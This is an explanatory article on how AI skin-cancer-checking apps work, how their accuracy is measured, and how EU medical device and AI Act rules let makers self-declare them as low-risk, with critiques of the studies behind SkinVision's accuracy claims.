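# Self-declared skin-checking apps and the limits of conformity assessment for AI

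## How a skin-checking app works and how it gets a CE mark

A skin-checking app is a smartphone app that photographs a mole or other mark on the skin and estimates whether the mark might be cancer. If the maker presents the app as a way to detect disease, EU law treats it as a medical device, and it needs a CE mark before it goes on sale. The CE mark is the manufacturer's statement that the product meets EU requirements. An independent body has to check riskier devices first, but manufacturers check the least risky ones themselves. For years, makers of skin-checking apps sold them as devices in this lowest-risk group.

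*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of research on skin-checking apps, cites an estimate of two to three million skin cancer cases a year worldwide. Only about 4% are melanoma, but melanoma can spread to other parts of the body and accounts for up to 75% of skin cancer deaths. When doctors identify it early, as many as 91–95% of patients survive for five years. An app could therefore save lives by sending people to a doctor sooner, but it could also lead to deaths if false reassurance makes people delay an appointment they would otherwise have made.

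### From photo to advice

Some apps forward the picture to a dermatologist. Others use an algorithm instead and return an answer immediately, and these are the ones that are hard to certify.

When a user photographs a mole, the app may first check whether the picture is sharp enough and prompt the user to retake it if it isn't. The software reads the picture as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A classifier turns that list into a single score, say between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious.

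Developers train the classifier on photographs of lesions whose diagnosis they already know. The classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training shifts these little by little until cancers tend to score high and harmless marks low. The scores therefore depend on the patterns in the photographs the developers happened to have. Nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand, so it contains no line such as "an irregular border is a bad sign" that an inspector could look up and judge. The score is not necessarily a probability, so 0.6 may not mean a 60% chance of cancer.

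In the last step, the app compares the score with a threshold that the developers set in advance, for example 0.6. If the score is at or above the threshold, the app advises the user to see a doctor. Otherwise, it shows "low risk". If the mole on the forearm scores 0.57, the user sees "low risk" but isn't told that the score was close to the threshold.

Freeman and colleagues found two CE-marked apps available for download. TeleSkin's skinScan gave one of two results, "typical" or "atypical". SkinVision gave one of three, separated by two thresholds. "Not much to worry about" came with advice to watch for changes, "some chaotic growth" with advice to consult a doctor, and "abnormal growth" with advice to consult one as soon as possible.

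### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Two figures describe how often the advice is right. Take 100 lesions, 10 of them cancers, with invented results:

| | App: "see a doctor" | App: "low risk" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears, here 72 out of 90, also 80%.

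Both figures move with the threshold. If the developers lower it, the same classifier might flag 9 of the 10 cancers but also 36 of the harmless lesions, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against 18 more needless appointments, which engineering can't settle. An app called Dr Mole showed its result as a bar filled to some percentage. Freeman and colleagues report that one research team testing it took 72.5% as the cut-off because sensitivity and specificity were equal there. That rule is convenient for a study but has no medical basis, since a missed melanoma does far more harm than a wasted visit. Anyone testing an app with three grades must similarly decide whether "moderate" counts as a flag. The reviewers went by the advice that came with the grade, and where the advice was ambiguous they calculated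 the figures both ways.

Developers often quote a different number, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a classifier scores a random cancer above a random harmless lesion, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten cancers and 90 harmless lesions make 900 pairs. If the cancer has the higher score in 792 of them, the AUC is 792/900, or 0.88.

That calculation uses no threshold, so the AUC is useful for comparing classifiers but rather uninformative about the advice a user gets. In the table above, the 8 flagged cancers must all score higher than the 72 cleared harmless lesions, so the classifier ranks those 576 pairs correctly. The 2 missed cancers must both score lower than the 18 flagged harmless lesions, so it ranks those 36 pairs wrongly. The other 288 pairs could be ranked correctly or wrongly. The same table is therefore compatible with any AUC from 0.64 to 0.96, and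 an AUC alone does not show how many cancers an app will miss.

### The Fitzpatrick scale

All of these figures are averages over the people whose lesions were included. To find out whether an app does worse on dark skin, researchers have to sort people by skin tone. Most use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 for a different purpose, to grade how skin reacts to sunlight. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, people report how red their skin was 24 hours after the first unprotected sun exposure of early summer, and how much it had tanned after seven days. The original scale had only four types, all for white skin. Type V came later, for brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin, as did type VI, for dark skin of African origin. The scale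 therefore mixes two criteria, using reaction to the sun for types I to IV and pigmentation or ethnic origin for types V and VI.

Doctors still find the scale useful for setting doses of ultraviolet treatment, but it is much less reliable as a label for photographs. Someone labelling a collection of images cannot ask the people in them how easily they burn, so has to judge their skin colour by eye. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* points out that the scale was never meant to represent colour. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* gives some idea of the resulting error. A dermatologist and a piece of software typed the same images and agreed exactly on 45.7% of them, and to within one type on 90.7%. The software rated skin darker by an average of 0.39 of a type. Since 81% of the images showed light skin, these figures are a poor guide to agreement on dark skin,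 where agreement matters most for skin apps.

The six Fitzpatrick types may also be too few. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* lists alternatives, including the Monk scale with 10 shades and a Pantone colour guide with 138. In *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025) calculated skin tone directly from the colour values in images. Their results matched the Monk categories well and the Fitzpatrick types less consistently. Fitzpatrick is still the usual scale, and it is good enough for coarse comparisons. A large gap in accuracy between types I–II and types V–VI is hard to attribute to labelling, but a small gap between neighbouring types could easily be noise.

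### The route to a CE mark

EU product laws follow a common pattern in which legislators set the requirements for a type of product, the manufacturer shows that its product meets them, and the product can then move freely across the Union. This pattern comes from a framework adopted in 2008. The framework supplies model provisions for each sector's law, including rules on the in-house and third-party bodies that assess products, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The European Commission (2026) is revising the framework and planned to propose a new text in the third quarter of 2026. For medical devices, the sector's law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which replaced the Medical Device Directive (MDD) in May 2021.

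Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. The clearest account of it for low-risk devices is *Guidance notes for manufacturers of class I medical devices* (2019), from the MDCG, a coordination group of member states' representatives. The manufacturer first confirms that its product is a medical device and works out the risk class. Both answers depend on the intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising.

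After that, the manufacturer has to meet general safety and performance requirements. The MDR defines performance as a device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer states, so a manufacturer that claims less has less to prove. The manufacturer must also run a risk management system and carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a planned review of the data on whether the device is safe and works. Devices in every class need a clinical evaluation, although the MDCG accepts that some makers of the lowest-risk devices may, in exceptional cases, justify doing without clinical data.

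The results go into a file called the technical documentation, which also describes the device, its intended users and patients, its design and its manufacture. The file usually includes a checklist of the requirements, showing which ones apply, how the manufacturer met each one and where the evidence is. A manufacturer that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

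Once the file is complete, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the device meets the requirements and makes the manufacturer legally responsible for it. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark. It must keep the file for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market and produce it if an authority asks. If the device is in the lowest class, authorities may never see the file unless they request it.

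National and sometimes regional authorities check products mostly after they go on sale, which is called market surveillance. BfArM's *Regulatory status, classification, categorisation of products* explains that Germany's federal device regulator can rule on a product's legal status or risk class when a manufacturer, a notified body or a regional authority applies to it. Only the authorities of the *Länder*, the federal states, can decide whether the product may be sold. Until somebody raises a question, the manufacturer's own classification stands.

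### Four risk classes and who checks each

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state designates to check higher-risk products before they are sold. Whether a manufacturer needs one depends on the product's risk class.

| Risk class | Level of risk | Example | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Manual wheelchair | The manufacturer alone |
| IIa | Low to medium | Hearing aid | The manufacturer and a notified body |
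| IIb | Medium to high | Dental implant | The manufacturer and a notified body |
| III | High | Pacemaker | The manufacturer and a notified body, plus an expert panel for some implants |

The first row is self-declaration, in which the manufacturer assesses the device's conformity itself and no outside body checks it before sale. The exceptions are class I devices that are sterile, that measure something or that surgeons reuse. These need a notified body, but only for that one aspect. For a measuring spoon, the notified body checks only whether it measures correctly.

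In principle, a buyer can tell from the CE mark whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because the body's identification number then follows the letters. If a medical device's CE mark has no number, only the manufacturer has assessed the device. Few people who download an app are likely to know this.

The MDR also added a classification rule that moved most software out of class I. How far that rule applies to an app again depends on the purpose its maker states.

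### Why legislators allow self-declaration

In the preamble to the MDR, the European Parliament and Council justify self-declaration for class I devices by the "low level of vulnerability" associated with them. If a wheelchair's armrest comes loose, for example, the user notices at once and the harm is probably small.

A second argument is that a simple product with a settled design is unlikely to behave unexpectedly. The MDCG's guidance accepts a version of this. A manufacturer that can show that its design has been safe for a number of years, and that the product has worked as intended throughout, has probably done enough for the design and manufacturing part of the file. The European Commission applied the same reasoning to higher-risk devices in March 2026. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2026) exempted further class IIb implants,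 including dental implants and bone wax, from a separate review of the file for every device, partly because of their "common, simple and stable design". Those products still go through a notified body, so this isn't self-declaration, but in both cases a long record with an unchanging product is accepted in place of a new review.

The shortage of notified bodies is another reason not to send them every device. If they had to review every sticking plaster and walking frame, the wait for heart valves would grow. Legislators already worried in 2017 that too few notified bodies would leave the market short of devices, and their concern proved justified. Very few bodies had been designated under the MDR when it took effect, certification backed up, and the EU has since postponed the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of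 the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the MDR, counts 51 designated bodies and more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. It also describes the costs of compliance as high and often disproportionate. The Commission was arguing for lighter rules and so had reason to emphasise the costs, but the postponed deadlines are enough to show the backlog.

These are good arguments for plasters and walking frames. But they rest on the assumption that a product behaves the same way for every buyer, which has to be inferred from how the rules work. The MDR requires manufacturers to keep "series production" in conformity, so that the ten-thousandth unit matches the one they tested. This treats variation mainly as a manufacturing fault. The rules do take some account of differences between buyers, because the file must name the intended patients and the instructions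 must carry warnings. For example, some people's skin reacts to the adhesive in a plaster, and a warning on the packet is a reasonable way to deal with that.

Every copy of a given version of a skin-checking app is identical, but the photographs its classifier receives vary with the skin, the kind of lesion, the phone's camera and the light in the room. The same version can therefore be much more likely to miss a cancer for one user than for another. Neither a thorough inspection of the code nor a perfect production record would reveal this difference.

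## How the stated purpose decides whether anyone checks the app

A company that wants to sell a mole checker in the EU must decide in turn whether the software is a medical device, what risk class it belongs to, and whether that class requires a notified body. The answers depend largely on the intended purpose, which the company writes itself. If the company concludes that the app belongs in class I, no notified body reviews its reasoning, so an app wrongly placed in that class skips the check most likely to catch the mistake. The MDR has a procedure for classification disputes between a manufacturer and its notified body, but it does not help here because the maker of a class I app has no notified body.

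### Whether the software is a medical device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or predicting disease. The older MDD did not mention prediction, so a company could have argued that an app that only estimated risk did not diagnose anything. That argument no longer works under the MDR.

What the software does with the data also matters. Under the MDCG's guidance on software, a program is not a medical device if it only stores, archives or transmits data, or runs simple searches on it. An app that only keeps dated photographs of a mole for the user to show a doctor is therefore not a medical device. If the developer adds a message such as "this mole has changed, see a doctor", the app becomes a medical device, because it now analyses the pictures for signs of disease.

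A company can also avoid medical device law by claiming less for its app. The MDR's preamble excludes software intended for lifestyle and well-being, so a company could train a classifier on melanomas, sell it as a "skin score" for people choosing a sun cream, and never mention cancer. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice gave manufacturers considerable freedom to define a product's purpose. BioSemi sold equipment for recording human brain activity, which it said was not for medical use. A competitor tried to stop the sales because the equipment had no CE mark as a medical device. The court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

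A disclaimer such as "for information only" protects a company much less than avoiding medical claims everywhere. Advertising counts towards the intended purpose, so small print in the app does not cancel a promise in the app store to spot melanoma early. The British regulator's guidance on apps rejects general disclaimers when the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, and the MDR forbids misleading claims about what a device can do. Avoiding medical claims helps even a company that suspects many of its customers photograph moles because they fear cancer. The same rule benefits makers of general-purpose chatbots if they state no medical purpose.

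US law has similar exemptions, though a mole checker is unlikely to qualify for them. In 2016 Congress excluded wellness software from the definition of a device, but only if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if that software serves health professionals, lets them review the basis for its recommendations, and does not analyse medical images. An app that tells a member of the public whether a photographed mole looks cancerous does not qualify for this second exclusion, because its user is not a health professional and it analyses a medical image.

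The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026. Some wearables that estimate blood pressure can now count as wellness products, for example, and decision-support software for professionals can in some cases give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Neither change helps a mole checker, because the limits on audience and images are set by statute, which FDA guidance cannot override.

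American companies that make medical claims also face advertising law. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission acted against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could assess melanoma risk from photographs. The commission did not need to decide whether the apps were medical devices or which class they belonged to.

### Why skin apps were class I under the old directive

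Most companies selling skin-checking apps made medical claims, so their software was a medical device and they had to choose a class for it. Under the MDD, class I was a defensible choice.

The 1993 directive sorted devices largely by how they acted on the body. Software counted as an "active" device, a category meant for equipment that runs on a power source. An active device for diagnosis went into class IIa if it supplied energy that the body absorbs, showed where a radioactive drug had travelled in the body, or allowed "direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes". Active devices that no specific rule covered went into class I.

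A phone camera supplies no relevant energy, because the directive exempted visible light, and it does not involve radioactive drugs. Only the phrase about vital processes could have put mole checkers in class IIa. Reading "direct diagnosis" on its own would have put them there, but the more natural reading is that the diagnosis, like the monitoring, has to concern a vital process. European guidance gave breathing, heart rate and blood pressure as examples, and the growth of a mole is not much like any of these.

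A company could legitimately put its mole checker in class I. The directive addressed the risk of direct injury from devices such as X-ray scanners, but its rules for active devices had no category for the harm a mole checker causes when a user believes a wrong answer and doesn't see a doctor.

### Rule 11 applied to a mole checker

The MDR added Rule 11, in Annex VIII, which classifies software by the decisions people take with it. The first part of the rule puts software meant to "provide information which is used to take decisions" about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A mole checker tells its user whether to see a doctor, and the user acts on the answer.

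A company might make the weak argument that booking an appointment is not a diagnostic decision, since the doctor makes the diagnosis later. But the rule does not say a doctor has to make the decision, and a user who stays at home after a "low risk" result has in practice ruled out cancer, at least for now.

Rule 11 then raises the class according to how much harm a decision could cause. If the decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration in health, the software is in class III. If it may cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, the software is in class IIb. Read literally, the rule puts a mole checker in class III, because a missed melanoma may be fatal. A false alarm alone could put it in class IIb, since a doctor may then cut out a harmless mole.

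In practice, there are other readings besides the literal one. The MDCG's guidance on software sets out a grid that combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the significance of the software's output. The grid is adapted from a 2014 framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators.

| What the output is for | Critical situation | Serious situation | Other situations |
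|---|---|---|---|
| To treat or diagnose | III | IIb | IIa |
| To drive clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| To inform clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The forum's framework includes the example of software that analyses the growth pattern of a skin lesion to identify whether it is malignant. This software falls in the highest of the framework's four categories, which corresponds to class III in the grid. A serious situation also counts as critical under the framework if lay people use the software without professional support, as users of a mole checker do.

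A company can still argue for a lower row by changing how it describes the app, without changing the classifier or its threshold. An app that "identifies melanoma" belongs in the top row, but if the company writes that the app "provides information to support a conversation with your doctor", it can argue for the bottom row and class IIa. The stated purpose can therefore affect how strict the outside review is, but every cell of the grid requires a notified body.

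The rest of Rule 11 adds little for skin apps. One clause covers software that monitors physiological processes, such as heart rhythm. The last clause puts all other software in class I, which excludes a mole checker as long as the first clause covers it. If several rules or clauses fit a device, the strictest applies.

### Older apps can stay on sale until the end of 2028

Some existing products have a transition period before Rule 11 fully applies to them. A company may keep selling a product during this period if it signed a class I declaration under the MDD before 26 May 2021 and the product now needs a notified body. The period originally ended in May 2024, but in 2023 the EU extended it to 31 December 2028, subject to conditions.

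The product must still comply with the old directive, must not have changed significantly in design or intended purpose, and must not present an unacceptable risk. The company had to have a quality management system that meets the MDR and apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, then sign an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. The MDR's rules on monitoring products in use and reporting incidents apply throughout.

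These deadlines should have removed companies that never intended to seek certification. An app whose maker had not applied by May 2024 lost its right to stay on sale as an old class I device. But the transition allows the others more than seven and a half years of sales under the MDR before a notified body must have approved them. Users can't easily tell which situation an app is in, because an older app in the transition has a CE mark without a notified body's number, and so does an app whose maker has wrongly put it in class I under the new rules.

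The ban on significant changes suits a wheelchair better than a classifier. The MDCG's 2020 guidance lists a change to an algorithm as an example of a significant change to software. A company that retrains its classifier because it misses too many cancers may therefore have to keep the improved version off sale until a notified body certifies it, while the weaker version remains lawful.

### The Hamburg judgment

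The best-known court test of Rule 11 for a skin app came from Hamburg. Patients used the app to photograph a skin problem and fill in a questionnaire about their medical history, and a dermatologist replied with a diagnosis and, where needed, treatment suggestions and a prescription. The app itself did not analyse the pictures. The company had declared it a class I device under the MDR. According to an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a rival app company argued that the app belonged in class IIa or higher and sought an injunction in fast-track proceedings.

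The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for the app's maker on 10 January 2024. On 20 June 2024 the Higher Regional Court reversed that decision (case 3 U 3/24) and barred the company from offering the app for its stated purpose unless the app was certified in class IIa, IIb or III.

The dispute depended on what "provide" means in Rule 11. The company argued that its app only passed information on without evaluating it. *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the court thought separating "simple" from "qualified" provision of information would create uncertainty. The dermatologist used what the app delivered and in most cases had no other information. That was enough for the first clause of Rule 11 to apply, whether or not the software had produced the information itself. The court added that a narrow reading would conflict with the MDR's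 aim of a high level of health protection.

It also argued, more narrowly, that the app did more than forward a message. The questions a patient saw depended on earlier answers, including the patient's own guess at the problem, so the app influenced what the dermatologist learned.

A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* sets out several objections to the judgment. Critics argue that the patient provides the information and the app only carries it. They fear that, under the court's reading, any communication software that forwards diagnostic information would need assessment by a notified body. They also argue that classification should reflect the concrete risk. In their view, sending a photograph does not in itself make a misdiagnosis more likely, particularly as the dermatologist can ask for more, and no conformity assessment can stop a doctor from misreading a photograph.

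An ordinary email program has no medical purpose, so Rule 11 doesn't cover it, even if a patient uses it to send a photograph of a rash. The fear about communication software therefore seems overstated. The objection about risk is more serious, because Rule 11 puts software in at least class IIa even when it adds almost no risk to an ordinary consultation. For this app, the adaptive questionnaire is probably the better basis for the court's result. A badly designed questionnaire could steer a dermatologist away from the right diagnosis, and an outside assessor could check for that.

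Some German legal scholars criticised the court on different grounds, arguing that the app may not have been a medical device at all. If it only transmitted data, the MDCG's exclusion might have covered it. The court had little reason to decide this, because both sides accepted that the app was a device. CMS suspects that the company wanted device status so that it could compete for tenders and statutory health insurers would pay for the app. If so, the company had commercial reasons both to have the app regulated as a device and to keep it in the lowest class.

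The argument against class I is stronger for an app that itself judges the photograph than it was in the Hamburg case, because such an app clearly produces information as well as passing it on. The court remarked that software which makes its own diagnoses already falls under Rule 10, the MDR's successor to the old rule for diagnostic devices. That remark is hard to apply to a mole checker, since Rule 10 keeps similar conditions about energy and vital processes. But that difficulty doesn't put the app back in class I, because the wording of Rule 11 still fits it and the stricter rule applies.

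The dispute continued after the judgment. Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reports that a changed version of the app was no longer subject to the ban. Such an injunction covers a particular product and its stated purpose, so a company that changes either can reopen the question of whether the ban applies. The Higher Regional Court is also a regional appeal court, so its judgment does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

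A competitor brought the case, and no regulator was a party. German law allows this because selling a device in the wrong class counts as unfair competition. Taylor Wessing explains that a company that self-declares avoids the time and cost of a notified body, and so gains an advantage over rivals that use one. This gives companies a motive to police one another, and the law gives them a fast way to do it. It works less well if every company in a market has put its app in class I, because none of them then has much reason to ask a court to examine the class. Users who receive false reassurance have no comparable procedure for challenging the class before they are harmed.

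### Why a class I app also escapes the AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a medical device counts as high-risk depends on its class, so software that looks for cancer does not qualify automatically.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. A mole checker in class IIa meets both conditions. If its maker puts it in class I and self-declares, it meets only the first and is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Annex III lists other high-risk uses, but a consumer mole checker does not obviously fit any of them.

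A company that wrongly chooses class I therefore avoids checks under both the MDR and the AI Act. The app would still legally be high-risk, because that depends on whether the MDR requires an outside assessment, and a company's mistake doesn't change what the MDR requires. In practice, the AI Act's duties have no effect until someone challenges the class.

If a skin app counts as high-risk, its provider must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people the app is intended for. The provider must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The MDR's general requirements apply to every class of device, but they include nothing as specific about training data.

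These duties do not yet apply to any class of device, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states' governments on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). They took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products under Annex I, and on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III.

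The amendments also narrow the term "safety component", according to a European Parliament summary. This should matter little for a mole checker, which is a product in its own right. The amendments also clarify the scope of the grace period for systems already on sale, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. In general, the duties apply to an older system only once its design changes significantly, so a company can put off stricter rules by leaving its classifier's design largely unchanged, as it can under the MDR's transition.

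### The proposed revision of the MDR

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the MDR, partly by moving some devices to lower classes. Its summary of the changes lists software among them. Notified bodies would also do less for devices in classes IIa and IIb. Before certification, they would examine the technical file of one representative device, which could stand for a company's entire portfolio. A company with several skin apps might have only one of its files examined.

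The proposal would also take devices out of the AI Act's main regime by moving the MDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, so the EU has to bring them in through the product's own legislation. Even a mole checker in class IIa or III would then be free of the AI Act's data and accuracy duties until the EU wrote equivalents into device law. The Digital Omnibus did not go as far. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* calls the result a "partial compromise" for medical devices, in contrast to machinery.

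In early December 2026 none of the MDR proposal is law, so Rule 11 applies as it has since 2021. Parliament's health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026). The Council also has to agree. During the Cypriot presidency in the first half of 2026, governments supported the aims but had not agreed on a common position, and they still had questions about the European Medicines Agency's role and about lighter requirements for well-established technologies (Agence Europe, *EU Member States support simplification of rules but are awaiting adjustments*).

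The case for lighter rules starts with delays in patients' access to devices. An evaluation of the current rules found these delays as well as the costs and the backlog, according to Amand-Eeckhout's summary for Parliament's research service, *Medical devices* (2026). MedTech Europe, the industry association, adds in *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) that the pressure on small and medium-sized companies is unsustainable. These companies make up around 90% of the industry, and most have fewer than 50 employees. The Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year across all devices and diagnostic tests.

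Rule 11 partly supports this argument. It puts an app that helps people choose a treatment for mild hay fever in class IIa, and a company can argue that a mole checker belongs in the same class, so both wait for the same notified bodies to assess them. People also lose out when a useful app never reaches the market because its maker can't afford certification, but nobody records that loss as an incident.

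The evidence for these costs comes mostly from those who bear them. Of the 427 submissions to the Commission's call for evidence, 199 came from companies, 61 from business associations and only one from a consumer organisation. The complaints may still be right, but the consultation was a poor way to learn how weaker checks would harm patients. The Commission also decided that the proposal needed no formal impact assessment, on the grounds that it consisted of targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives.

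CPME (2026), a body representing European doctors, objects to the part on AI and wants the AI Act to keep treating devices as it does now. It argues that the Act already allows simplified compliance for medical devices, and that more guidance would help industry without another change in the law.

The mole checker is a good test of the wording on classes that Parliament and the Council eventually agree. A rule could lower the class of hay fever apps and still require a notified body for software that may miss a fatal disease, but it would need to set the class by the worst likely result of a wrong answer. If the class depended on how strongly the company describes the output, a mole checker sold as "information about your skin" might return to self-declaration.

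One measure in the proposal would make such wording easier to challenge. It would write into law a procedure for national authorities to coordinate on whether a device is in the right class, with advice from expert panels if needed. In the version for diagnostic tests, an authority that disputes the class of a CE-marked product consults the other member states, which have 30 days to object. If one does, an expert panel has another 30 days to give an opinion, and the authority then decides. This would let regulators challenge more classifications, as a competitor did in Hamburg, but only for products already on sale and only if an authority notices that the class is wrong.

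## What independent studies found about the apps' accuracy

Class I apps need no outside check before sale, so independent researchers mostly tested them once people could already download them.

### Nine small studies

Freeman and colleagues looked for every study up to April 2019 that compared an app's answers with a diagnosis or an expert's advice. They found nine, covering six named apps if SkinVision and its predecessor count as two. The studies were small, with 15 to 199 lesions each. The reviewers found no published study of TeleSkin's skinScan, one of the two CE-marked apps still available.

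The original review made this unclear because one of its nine studies had tested an app called SkinScan. In a correction two weeks later, Freeman and colleagues explained that this SkinScan was an early form of SkinVision and was unrelated to TeleSkin's app. The correction changed SkinVision's total in the abstract from two studies and 252 lesions to three studies and 267 lesions. In the added study, the early app rated none of five melanomas as high risk and only one as moderate.

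SkinVision's best result in the review was a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. These figures come from one Dutch study with a test set of 108 lesions, not from all 267 lesions. Of the 108, 35 were cancers or precursors of cancer, and the app flagged 28 of them. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 63% to 92%. Only three of the 35 were melanomas. Most of the others were basal cell carcinomas, a common and much less deadly cancer, or actinic keratoses, patches of sun damage that can become cancerous.

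The result also depended on the app's questionnaire about the lesion's appearance and symptoms. From the photograph alone, the same version had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 56%, and an older version had a sensitivity of 26%.

Three of the nine studies compared the apps with a dermatologist's advice rather than a diagnosis. In one of them, SkinVision gave a high-risk rating to two of the eight lesions that the dermatologist thought needed further investigation. In another, it did so for six of nine. These figures measure agreement with a dermatologist, who may also be wrong.

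### How the study designs affect the results

Freeman and colleagues expected the apps to do worse in ordinary use than in these studies. Most of the design flaws they found make the apps look better than they are, although the choice of lesions can make them look either better or worse.

Seven of the nine studies recruited only people who were already seeing a dermatologist or waiting for a surgeon to remove a lesion. In at least five, a clinician chose which lesions to test. Some researchers then left out difficult cases, as in an American study of 188 lesions that excluded harmless types resembling melanoma. Most studies accepted only pigmented lesions, which leaves out the 2–8% of melanomas that have no pigment. These exclusions all make the apps look more accurate. But the harmless lesions in a clinic have often worried a doctor already, so they probably look more like cancer than the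 marks people photograph at home. An app that wrongly flags many of them might do better on ordinary freckles.

The photographs were also better than most users could take, especially of a hard-to-see spot like their own shoulder blade. The researchers took the pictures themselves in seven studies, generally under good conditions and with a single model of phone, and used archived images in the other two. Some teams made up to ten attempts to get a picture the app would accept.

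Even when staff took the pictures, the apps often gave no result. At a Dutch skin cancer day, SkinVision could not assess 90 of 199 lesions (45%) after up to five attempts each, and the researchers calculated its accuracy from the other 109. Experts judged nine of those to be cancers or precursors, and the app rated six of them as high risk, a sensitivity of 67%. If cancers and precursors were equally common among the 90 unassessed lesions, there were about seven more, and the app rated only six of about 16 as high risk, or 38%. The 67% overstates how often someone with a cancer would have received a warning, although a failed photograph is less dangerous than a false "low risk" because the user knows that the app gave no result.

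A German team testing SkinVision took at least three photographs of each lesion and excluded lesions for which the app gave conflicting ratings, such as high risk for one photograph and low risk for another. In total, the team excluded 51 of 195 lesions because of conflicting ratings or unusable photographs. At home, a user might photograph an inconsistently rated lesion only once and believe whichever rating the app gave.

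The researchers also needed to know which lesions were really harmless. The surest method is histology, in which a laboratory examines the removed tissue. Otherwise, a doctor can re-examine the lesion some months later. In the Dutch study behind the 80% figure, only 38% of lesions had histology. For the rest, the researchers relied on a dermatologist's opinion, without follow-up.

If the app and the dermatologist both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, the study counted the app as correct. If only the dermatologist made the mistake, the study counted a false alarm against the app. The first error is probably more common, since an early melanoma that looks harmless to a dermatologist is likely to look harmless in a photograph too. The lack of follow-up therefore probably inflates sensitivity, by an unknown amount. In five of the nine studies, it was also unclear whether the person making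 the final diagnosis already knew the app's result, which could have biased the diagnosis towards it.

### The maker's figure of 95%

A study of a newer version of SkinVision reported much better figures, with a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 78.3%. Its lead author, Andreea Udrea, was a researcher at SkinVision, according to DigitalHealth.London's *New study finds SkinVision detects 95% of skin cancer*. HealthExec's *Skin cancer may be diagnosable by algorithmic smartphone app* reports that the research team considered the sensitivity notable because smartphone photographs vary so much in quality.

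However, experts in clinics had taken most of the photographs of cancers. Of the 285 cancers and precursors, 195 came from the earlier German and Dutch clinic studies. The other 90 were melanomas from SkinVision's own users. The study included these only if the app had rated the lesion as moderate or high risk, a dermatologist had rated it as high risk, and the user had then uploaded a laboratory result. This group therefore could not include any melanoma that the app had rated as low risk.

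Removing those 90 melanomas hardly changes the sensitivity. The new version flagged 271 of the 285 lesions (95.1%), so even if it flagged all 90 of the users' melanomas, it must have flagged 181 of the 195 clinic lesions (93%). The larger problem is that the study never included users' melanomas that the app had missed, and recalculating the sensitivity can't correct for that. The 93% is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because researchers had already tried an earlier revision of the app on lesions from the same two studies. Developers who repeatedly use the same test cases tend to produce software that suits those cases.

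The specificity has a different weakness. The study counted 6,000 lesions as harmless based on a dermatologist's online review of a single photograph of each. Nobody examined the tissue or saw the patients again, so some of the lesions may have been missed melanomas. The journal that published the study later published a reply titled *Sensitivity and specificity of SkinVision are likely to have been overestimated* (2020).

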